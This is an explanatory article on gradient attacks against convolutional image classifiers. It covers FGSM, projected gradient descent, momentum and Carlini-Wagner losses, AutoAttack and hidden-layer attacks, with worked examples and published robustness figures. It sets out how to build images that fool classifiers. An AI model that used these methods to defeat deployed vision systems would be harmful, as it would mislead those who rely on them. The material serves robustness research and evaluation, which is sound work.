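# How gradient attacks make convolutional neural networks misclassify images, and how small disturbances spread through the layers

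## What is a convolutional network, and what counts as an attack on one?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what a picture shows. It passes the picture through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before, and ends with a score for each possible label. In a gradient attack, the attacker computes which small change to the pixels would most raise the network's error, then applies it. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. The altered picture looks the same to a person but gets the wrong label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) describes such pictures as "almost indistinguishable from natural data".

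A change to the pixels must pass through every layer of the network to affect the label, and a network may have a dozen layers or more than a hundred. The disturbance at a layer is the difference between its output for the changed picture and its output for the clean one. Researchers have measured disturbances in several ways, and they disagree about where the error arises. Some attribute it to the layers nearest the pixels, while others find that the wrong class appears only near the last layer. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing the parts of a network.

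### One picture, layer by layer

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a block of 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this block. A filter 3 pixels wide and 3 high spans all three colours, so it holds 27 weights. At each position, the filter multiplies the 27 numbers beneath it by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant. The grid of sums is that filter's feature map. Training sets the weights, and a filter may end up responding to edges at a particular angle, for example.

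A layer has many filters. If the first layer has 64, it turns the photograph into 64 feature maps, and each filter in the second layer spans all 64. Changes to the picture spread quickly through these layers. A 3×3 window covers a single pixel at nine positions, so changing that pixel can change 9 × 64 = 576 numbers in the first layer's output. The affected patch is five positions wide after the second layer and seven after the third.

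The rectifier, or ReLU, then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear formula. ReLU also blocks some disturbances. If an attack moves a number from −3 to −2, the output is zero in both cases, so the change goes no further.

Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small square, commonly 2×2, which halves the height and width. Average pooling keeps the mean.

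Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up training. During training, this step subtracts the mean over the current batch of images from each value and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. It uses the same four numbers at every position in a feature map. After training, the means and deviations are fixed, so the step only multiplies each map by a constant and adds another constant. Subtracting the clean output from the attacked one cancels the added constant but not the multiplication, so a factor above 1 enlarges any disturbance that reaches this step.

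At the end, a linear layer computes one weighted sum of the last features for each class. These raw scores are the logits. Suppose there are three classes and a photograph of a cat yields logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In this example, softmax gives 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for ship. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the logits alone determine the label. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 4 − 2 = 2. When the margin is negative, the label is wrong.

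### VGG, ResNet and their training pictures

Two families of network recur in the experiments. One is VGG, named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. VGG has a simple design. Nearly all its versions use only 3×3 filters, with a ReLU after every hidden layer. Five rounds of max pooling reduce the maps from 224×224 to 7×7, while the number of filters per layer rises from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit has a weight for every number in the layer before. The number in a name like VGG-16 is the number of layers that have weights, here 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected. About 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights are in the first fully connected layer. The original design has no batch normalisation, which was introduced a few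 months later.

The other family began with a puzzle. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that plain networks got worse when they added layers, even on the training images, where a deeper network ought to do at least as well. On validation images, a plain network of 34 layers made 28.5% errors and one of 18 layers 27.9%. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of two or three layers computes some function F of its input x, and the network then adds the input back:

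y = F(x) + x

With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%. Networks with these connections are called ResNets, and in the same paper they have up to 152 layers for large photographs. Batch normalisation follows each convolution. Average pooling reduces every final 7×7 map to one number, and a single linear layer produces the logits. A skip connection passes disturbances on unchanged, so any error in x is still in the sum, together with the change it causes in F's output.

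He and colleagues tested their networks on two image collections that later work on attacks also uses. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual competition form, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, from which these networks take crops of 224×224 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, about one forty-ninth as many as an ImageNet crop. To suit these sizes, the CIFAR-10 ResNets start with 3×3 filters on full-size maps, whereas the ImageNet ones start with 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, followed immediately by a pooling layer. Terms such as "the third layer" and "early" therefore mean rather different things in different papers.

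### Training lowers the loss, an attack raises it

Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. If an attack moved the logits to 2.5 for cat and 3 for dog, the cat's probability would drop to 36.6%, the loss would rise to about 1.0, and the margin would be −0.5.

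The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute it. The program first runs the image forward and stores every layer's output, then works backward from the loss. The derivative for each logit is the predicted probability of its class, minus 1 if that class is correct. For the clean cat, the derivatives are −0.133 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for ship, so raising the dog score increases the loss about seven times as fast as raising the ship score. The program then applies the chain rule at each layer, multiplying the derivatives computed so far by that layer's own derivatives and passing the result to the layer below.

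Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. The backward pass can also continue to the pixels, and a single pass then gives the derivative with respect to each of the 150,528 input values. Finding these derivatives by changing one value slightly at a time would take a separate run of the network for each value.

Lecture notes from MIT set training and attack next to each other as two optimisation problems. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, they are

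training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ inside an allowed set

Training uses gradient descent, which changes the network's weights against the gradient to reduce the loss while the pixels stay fixed. An attack uses gradient ascent, changing the pixels along the gradient to increase the loss without altering the weights. The most widely used attack is nevertheless called "projected gradient descent", a name that Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls incorrect because the method increases the loss.

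### How far a pixel may move

Without a limit on the changes, the attack would be trivial, because anyone can replace a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers call this limit the budget, write it as ε, and commonly measure the size of a perturbation with either the L∞ or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits the combined change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one spot.

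The budget most often quoted for colour images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image therefore discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). So 8/255 is eight of the smallest possible steps, or about 3% of the way from black to full brightness. An attack can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. It can lower a value of 3 only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

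Even this small budget permits far too many images to search without a gradient. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings, which makes about 10^3780 permitted images. The same budget also allows a greater L2 length on larger images. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on an ImageNet crop.

Budgets from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, but on images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable to 8/255. Either norm is also only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values near the edges of objects by far more than eight steps, though hardly any viewer would see it.

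### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label, such as "ship" for a photograph of a cat. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first ten years, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker can use gradient descent to lower the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the correct class.

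Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network itself, including its weights, and can run backpropagation through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) separates score-based attacks, which use the network's numerical scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. It also lists transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, computes a gradient attack on it, and submits the result to the real target, hoping it works there too.

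Research on how disturbances spread is nearly always white-box, because measuring a layer's activations requires access to the network's internals. Real attackers often have less access, but assuming full access is sensible when the aim is to find out how badly a network can fail.

### The reports of 2013

Two groups described gradient attacks on quite different systems in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) were computer security researchers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, their 2013 paper, which went online in 2017, mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. They attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and small neural networks with one hidden layer, but no convolutional networks. Since removing material from a PDF tends to break it, they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. An attacker with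 full knowledge of a linear classifier could almost always evade it with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and trained a substitute classifier on them did nearly as well.

The small neural networks held up better at first, for a reason that is visible in the chain rule. With g for the network's output between 0 and 1, δ_k for the output of hidden unit k, and v_ki and w_k for the weights into and out of that unit, the derivative for input i is

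∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k δ_k (1 − δ_k) v_ki

When the network classifies a file with high confidence, g is close to 0 or 1, so the factor g(1 − g) is nearly zero and the gradient is too small for the attack to follow. The networks had seemed strong largely because attacks stalled in this way. Biggio and colleagues got many of the stalled attacks to progress again by adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files.

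They also altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier classified it as a "7". They limited the total change across all pixels to 5,000 grey levels, enough to take about 19 pixels from black to white. The changes were therefore plain to see, and were not meant to be invisible.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first attack on deep image classifiers. They picked a wrong label and searched for the image closest to the original, in L2 distance, that the network would give that label. The search balanced this distance against the loss for the wrong label, with no fixed limit on the distance. On ImageNet, people could not tell the resulting images from the originals. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different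 number of layers or different training images.

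## How do gradient attacks find a harmful change to an image?

Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, most later attackers fix the budget ε in advance and look for the perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that raises the loss most. No formula gives this perturbation for a deep network, because the loss depends on thousands of pixel values and has many peaks. But the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss at any image by backpropagation. Attacks differ mainly in how far they follow one gradient before computing the next, and in which loss they use.

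### One step along the gradient

Close to the image x, a straight-line formula approximates the loss:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the derivative for pixel value i. The attacker cannot change loss(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. Under an L∞ budget, each δ_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Each term therefore reaches its maximum separately, at +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. In one line,

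δ = ε · sign(g)

and the approximate rise in the loss is ε Σ|g_i|. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Even a pixel with a tiny derivative moves by the full ε, since moving it uses up none of the other pixels' allowance.

Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance. The sum Σ g_i δ_i equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points the same way as g and has the full permitted length:

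δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the loss is (4, 3) and ε is 0.1. Under L∞, the sign step (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.7. A step in the direction of the gradient would have to stop at (0.1, 0.075) to keep each pixel's change within ε, and would raise the loss by only about 0.625. Under L2, the best step is (0.08, 0.06), which raises the loss by about 0.5. A step of the same length that changes both pixels equally would raise it by about 0.495.

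For logistic regression, a classifier with a single linear score, the FGSM step is exactly the change that raises the loss most within the L∞ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white. Their convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of images after a step of 0.1 on rescaled pixels.

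When a step is too small to switch any ReLU in a deep network on or off, the logits are a linear function of the pixels along that step. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that FGSM always raises the loss for steps this small. A larger step switches some ReLUs, so the gradient at the starting image no longer describes the slope where the step ends.

### Two pixels and one ReLU

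A small example shows how this goes wrong. An image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5. A network with two classes gives it the margin

m = 1.12 − x₁ − x₂ + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.55)

The clean margin is 0.12, so the label is correct. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. The budget is 0.10, so each pixel may take any value from 0.40 to 0.60.

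At the start, the ReLU outputs zero, so raising either pixel lowers the margin at a rate of 1. FGSM raises both by 0.10. The straight-line formula predicts a margin of 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 at (0.60, 0.60), which would mean a wrong label. The actual margin is 1.12 − 1.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the attack fails. The ReLU switches on once x₂ passes 0.55, and raising x₂ further then increases the margin at a rate of 2.

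An attack with steps of 0.06 recomputes the gradient after each one:

| Step | Pixels | Margin | What lowers the margin from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.12 | raise both |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.03 | raise x₁, lower x₂ |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.02 | raise both |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.56) | −0.01 | the label is already wrong |

The second step would have taken x₁ to 0.62, outside the budget, so the attack clipped it to 0.60, and it did so again on the third step. After three steps, the attack had found an adversarial example that FGSM missed with the same budget.

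Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method, also known as iterative FGSM:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ loss(x_t, y)) )

where α is the step size. Under L∞, clipping moves every value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. Under L2, the attack takes normalised-gradient steps and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it gets longer. Mathematicians call such a return to the permitted set a projection, hence the "projected" in projected gradient descent, or PGD. It counts as descent only if, like Mądry and colleagues, one applies it to the negative of the loss.

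### What the extra steps gain

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared one-step and ten-step attacks on the same ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images that every network classified correctly and an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Three of the networks belong to the Inception family, another line of convolutional networks. None had any defence. The figures are the share of images that the attack made the network misclassify:

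| Network under attack | FGSM, 1 step | Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | With momentum, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1/255 to 40/255. The iterative attacks soon reached 100% success as the budget grew, while the success rate of FGSM, which takes a single full-length step, fell at large budgets. The same thing happens in the two-pixel network, where an FGSM step of 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.02 and a step of 0.10 leaves a margin of 0.07.

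Mądry and colleagues report a similar comparison on a CIFAR-10 network that they trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learned, a method called adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

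### Random starts

Repeated steps can still get stuck. With steps of 0.10 instead of 0.06, the two-pixel attack goes to (0.60, 0.60) and then (0.60, 0.50), and it alternates between these two points forever, with margins of 0.07 and 0.02. If it starts instead from a random point within the budget, such as (0.45, 0.46), the same steps lead through (0.55, 0.56) and (0.60, 0.46) to (0.60, 0.56), where the label is wrong. This is why PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts at a random point near the image and often repeats the search from several such points.

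Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 0.3. The network's robust accuracy was 91.8% after one run and 89.3% after twenty. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss. The perturbations were at angles close to 90° to each other, as random ones would be, and some pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. Because the final losses were still nearly equal, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

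The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks, but it failed badly for many later defences because of the loss and the step size.

### Momentum and chosen targets

An iterative attack may also fit one network too closely. Of the adversarial examples that Dong and colleagues made on Inception v3, 25.3% also fooled ResNet-152 when they came from FGSM, but only 16.2% when they came from the ten-step attack. Momentum is their remedy. The attack keeps a running total v of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

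v_(t+1) = μ · v_t + g_t / ‖g_t‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(v_(t+1))

Dividing by ‖g_t‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 1, the best value in their tests, all past gradients count equally. Successive steps then point in more similar directions, and the search is less likely to end on a narrow peak that exists in only one network. Momentum raised the transfer rate to ResNet-152 to 35.6%. It did not improve the success rate against Inception v3 itself, because the plain iterative attack already succeeded every time.

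Adversarial examples transferred even more often when the attack targeted several networks at once by averaging their logits. Examples made on three networks fooled a fourth, Inception v3, in 87.9% of cases when the attack used momentum and 72.1% without it.

A targeted attack steps down the loss for the target class instead:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t − α · sign(∇ loss(x_t, target)) )

The size of the change needed depends heavily on which wrong class the attack targets. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify an MNIST digit as each of the nine wrong digits. With one version of their attack, the change had an average L2 length of 1.95 for the easiest wrong class and 5.89 for the hardest.

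Targeted runs are useful even to an attacker who will accept any wrong label. An untargeted attack can move the image toward a class that looks close at first but turns out to be hard to reach, while nine targeted runs each try a different wrong class.

### Losses that keep their slope

All these attacks need a nonzero gradient, and cross-entropy does not guarantee one. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 does not change its labels. But it changes the cat photograph's logits for cat, dog and ship from 4, 2 and 0 to 400, 200 and 0, which lowers the probability of "dog" to about 10^(−87). In 32-bit arithmetic, that rounds to zero and the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. Every derivative of the loss is then zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD does not move. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on small networks had stalled in much the same way.

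Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax by working on the logits. Their attack looks for a small perturbation and a wrong label together:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of the target, −κ )

With κ = 0, f reaches zero once the target class has the highest score, after which the attack only shrinks δ. With a larger κ, the attack keeps lowering f until the target's score leads the next highest by κ. The constant c balances the size of δ against f, and the attack chooses it by trying several values. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which keeps pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping. They also start the search from several random points near the image.

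Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST cases. With a random target, this logit difference succeeded every time, with an average L2 length of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its changes averaged 4.35. A version that used softmax probabilities instead of logits succeeded in only 44% of cases. They attribute the weaker results to the changing slope. The average gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about 2^(−20) at clean images and 2^(−1) at the nearest adversarial examples, roughly half a million times as steep, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large later on. The target's logit, by contrast, rises almost in a straight line between the two images.

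An untargeted attack with a fixed budget applies the same idea by minimising the margin directly. Many papers call the negative of the margin the CW loss. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with this loss left a robust accuracy of 46.8% after 30 steps, close to the 45.8% left by 20 steps with cross-entropy. The choice of loss matters most on networks with extreme logits.

### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

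By 2020, researchers who proposed a new defence typically tested it by running PGD with a step size they had chosen themselves. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They objected that a fixed step is often too long or too short, that the loss stops rising after a few steps no matter how many more are run, and that PGD doesn't adjust to whether it is making progress.

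Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at shrinking intervals. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. The attack also has a momentum term, and the user chooses only the number of steps.

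In the two-pixel example, halving the step size from 0.10 to 0.05 is enough to end the cycle. The best point that steps of 0.10 reach is (0.60, 0.50), where the margin is 0.02. A step of 0.05 from there leads to (0.60, 0.55), where the margin is −0.03, the lowest within the budget.

Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so they divided it by another difference between logits:

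DLR = − (logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it. The name stands for difference of logits ratio.

They tested both changes on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, APGD left 48.53%, so the new loss accounted for most of the gain. The difference on a single network can be far greater. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, APGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%.

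No single attack was best in every case, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | Information it uses | How AutoAttack runs it |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | gradients | untargeted, 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
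| Square Attack | output scores only | up to 5,000 queries |

*Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the perturbation within a size limit that gives the highest loss. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. This can happen when a defence only hides the gradient and leaves the adversarial examples in place, which is called gradient masking.

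Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them and more than 30 in 8. On one network, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to 0.00%. The targeted DLR version was the most dependable of the four attacks, but it sometimes left accuracy more than 10 points higher than the best single attack did. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 44.04%, only slightly lower than after a plain 20-step PGD attack, so their training had produced real resistance.

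### The standard tests in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) traces the usual setting, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, to Mądry and colleagues. Some researchers add other attacks, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). FGSM and plain PGD are still used as quick checks and as parts of other attacks. Good practice also includes an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

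The main criticism of AutoAttack is that it tests one budget at a time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one network may be more robust than another at 8/255 but less robust at a larger budget. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. AutoAttack also doesn't show how much more accuracy a better attack could remove.

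Scionis and colleagues instead propose a set of attacks that, like FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest perturbation that works. Once an attacker knows the size of that perturbation for every image, they can find the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images that need a larger one. Scionis and colleagues choose the attacks, and the number of passes through the network each may use, so that the set comes close to the best result of a much larger pool. Under L2, with 4,000 passes per image, the set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L∞, the norm that most rankings use, it did so on 10 of 13 at best, so a careful tester would run both.

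All such figures are upper limits, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a better attack might find one where others failed.

### Aiming at a hidden layer

The attacks described so far use the network's final output. An attacker with access to the activations can target an intermediate layer instead, and two methods do this for different purposes.

The intermediate level attack is a way to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, begin with an ordinary adversarial example x′ made on a network that the attacker does have. They compute the disturbance it causes at a chosen layer l,

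d′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x)

where F_l(x) is the layer's output for image x. Then they return to the clean image and search, with sign steps and clipping as before, for a new image x″ whose disturbance d″ at that layer maximises the dot product d″ · d′. The dot product grows when d″ gets longer and when it points more nearly in the direction of d′.

Huang and colleagues reason that the direction of an ordinary attack is a useful hint but too specific to the network it came from, and that a longer disturbance usually does more harm. The budget limits the disturbance's length in the pixels but not in a hidden layer, where two perturbations of equal pixel size can cause disturbances of very different lengths. So the attack can follow the original direction less closely to make the disturbance in the hidden layer longer, without making the change to the image more visible.

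Their tests support the idea. On CIFAR-10, they compared 20 steps of the momentum attack with a combination of 10 momentum steps followed by 10 steps of their own attack, all computed on a ResNet-18. The combination was more effective against two networks that neither attack had used, lowering accuracy to 37.7% instead of 45.1% for GoogLeNet and to 30.4% instead of 35.1% for a DenseNet. It was weaker against the ResNet-18 itself, leaving 11.3% accuracy instead of 5.7%, as expected if the new attack fits its source network less closely.

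The improvement was larger on ImageNet, at a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. Huang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier attack designed for transfer, using Inception v3 as the source. The accuracy of Inception v4 was 50.2% under the earlier attack and 26.7% under theirs. The result depends on the layer, which they choose by measuring disturbances in the source network alone.

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) instead aims to break a defended network faster when the attacker has full access to it. It freezes the network and trains a small classifier on the output of each residual block. The classifier averages each feature map to one number and applies a single linear layer. Researchers call such classifiers linear probes when they use them to study what a layer contains. The attack takes the logits of one of these classifiers and those of the network's real output, and divides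 each set by its own margin so that extreme values cannot shrink the gradient. It then mixes the two sets and follows the gradient of the combined loss. Once the small classifier is wrong, the attack uses only the real output.

Yu and colleagues argue that a defence can make the loss at the output nearly flat around an image while the hidden features still change steeply, so the hidden classifier supplies a usable gradient where the output does not. On four defended CIFAR-10 networks, their attack, LAFEAT, needed between 4 and 160 steps to overtake APGD with the DLR loss, which had ten runs of 100 steps. When they switched parts of LAFEAT on and off across 14 defences, adding the hidden layer lowered accuracy more than the new loss, the shrinking step size or the use of several targets.

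With pixel changes limited to 8/255, one defence kept 78.68% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, 13.42% under AutoAttack and 11.16% under LAFEAT, which also uses hidden layers. A network with ordinary adversarial training kept 49.21% under AutoAttack and 49.11% under LAFEAT. Using a hidden layer therefore helps most where the gradient at the output is poor, and adds very little where AutoAttack already works well.

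## Why can a change too small to notice be enough?

With a budget of 2/255, an attack can move each colour value by only two of its smallest steps, which nobody would see. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of such attacks by the number of values that move together. Take a classifier with a single linear score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so a sign step raises the score by ε · Σ|w_i|, or ε · m · n for n pixels whose weights have an average size of m. The total rise therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

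A photograph of 224×224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has magnitude m = 0.001, with some weights positive and others negative. With ε = 2/255, the change to each value adds less than 0.00001 to the score s, but together the changes add 1.18. If s is the difference between two logits, that is enough to overturn a lead of 1. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect, because about half of its contributions are negative and nearly cancel the positive ones. They typically total ε · m · √n, or about 0.003, which is 388 times smaller than the attack's total.

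An experiment on MNIST digits is consistent with this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training it on images with random noise of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes add up in the same way in deep networks because designers choose components such as ReLU to behave almost linearly, which makes training easier.

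In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the unaltered image's score is also a sum of n terms. If that score grows as fast as the attack's contribution, extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

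They also made up two classes of images that a linear classifier can separate, and the classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone can see.

The weakness therefore depends on how well the weights match the picture, as well as on the number of inputs. In the black-and-white example, all the pixels in the right half push the clean score the same way. When the signs of the weights have little to do with the picture, the clean contributions mostly cancel, so the clean score grows only with √n while the attack's contribution grows with n. Tanay and Griffin's test doesn't settle what happens in this case, because enlarging a digit adds pixels but no new detail.

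### Margin divided by gradient

The comparison between the clean score and the attack's effect also works for deep networks. Let g(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one wrong class. The wrong class draws level when g reaches zero. By the same straight-line formula that FGSM uses for the loss, a perturbation of L2 length r lowers g by at most r · ‖∇g(x)‖₂, so the distance to the wrong label is roughly

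r ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula as the distance to a plane that touches the boundary between the two classes. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) extends it to other norms. For an L∞ limit on the change, the formula divides the lead by the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives. That sum is 150.5 in the linear example, so a change of 0.0066 per value, or 1.7/255, erases a lead of 1. When there are several wrong classes, the nearest is the one with the smallest ratio, which may not be the one with the second-highest logit.

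Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the margin and the gradient by 100, so the distance, which is their ratio, does not change. A large margin therefore protects an image only if the gradient has not grown in proportion.

The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, the margin is 0.12 and both derivatives are −1, which gives a distance of 0.12/2 = 0.06. But the ReLU switches on before the change gets that large, and the nearest point where the margin reaches zero, (0.57, 0.55), is 0.07 away. *Neural Expansion* (2026) includes this error in the formula as a remainder, the difference between the network's true output at the boundary and the straight-line prediction. It subtracts the size of the remainder from the margin, so the rule holds only when the remainder is small compared with the margin.

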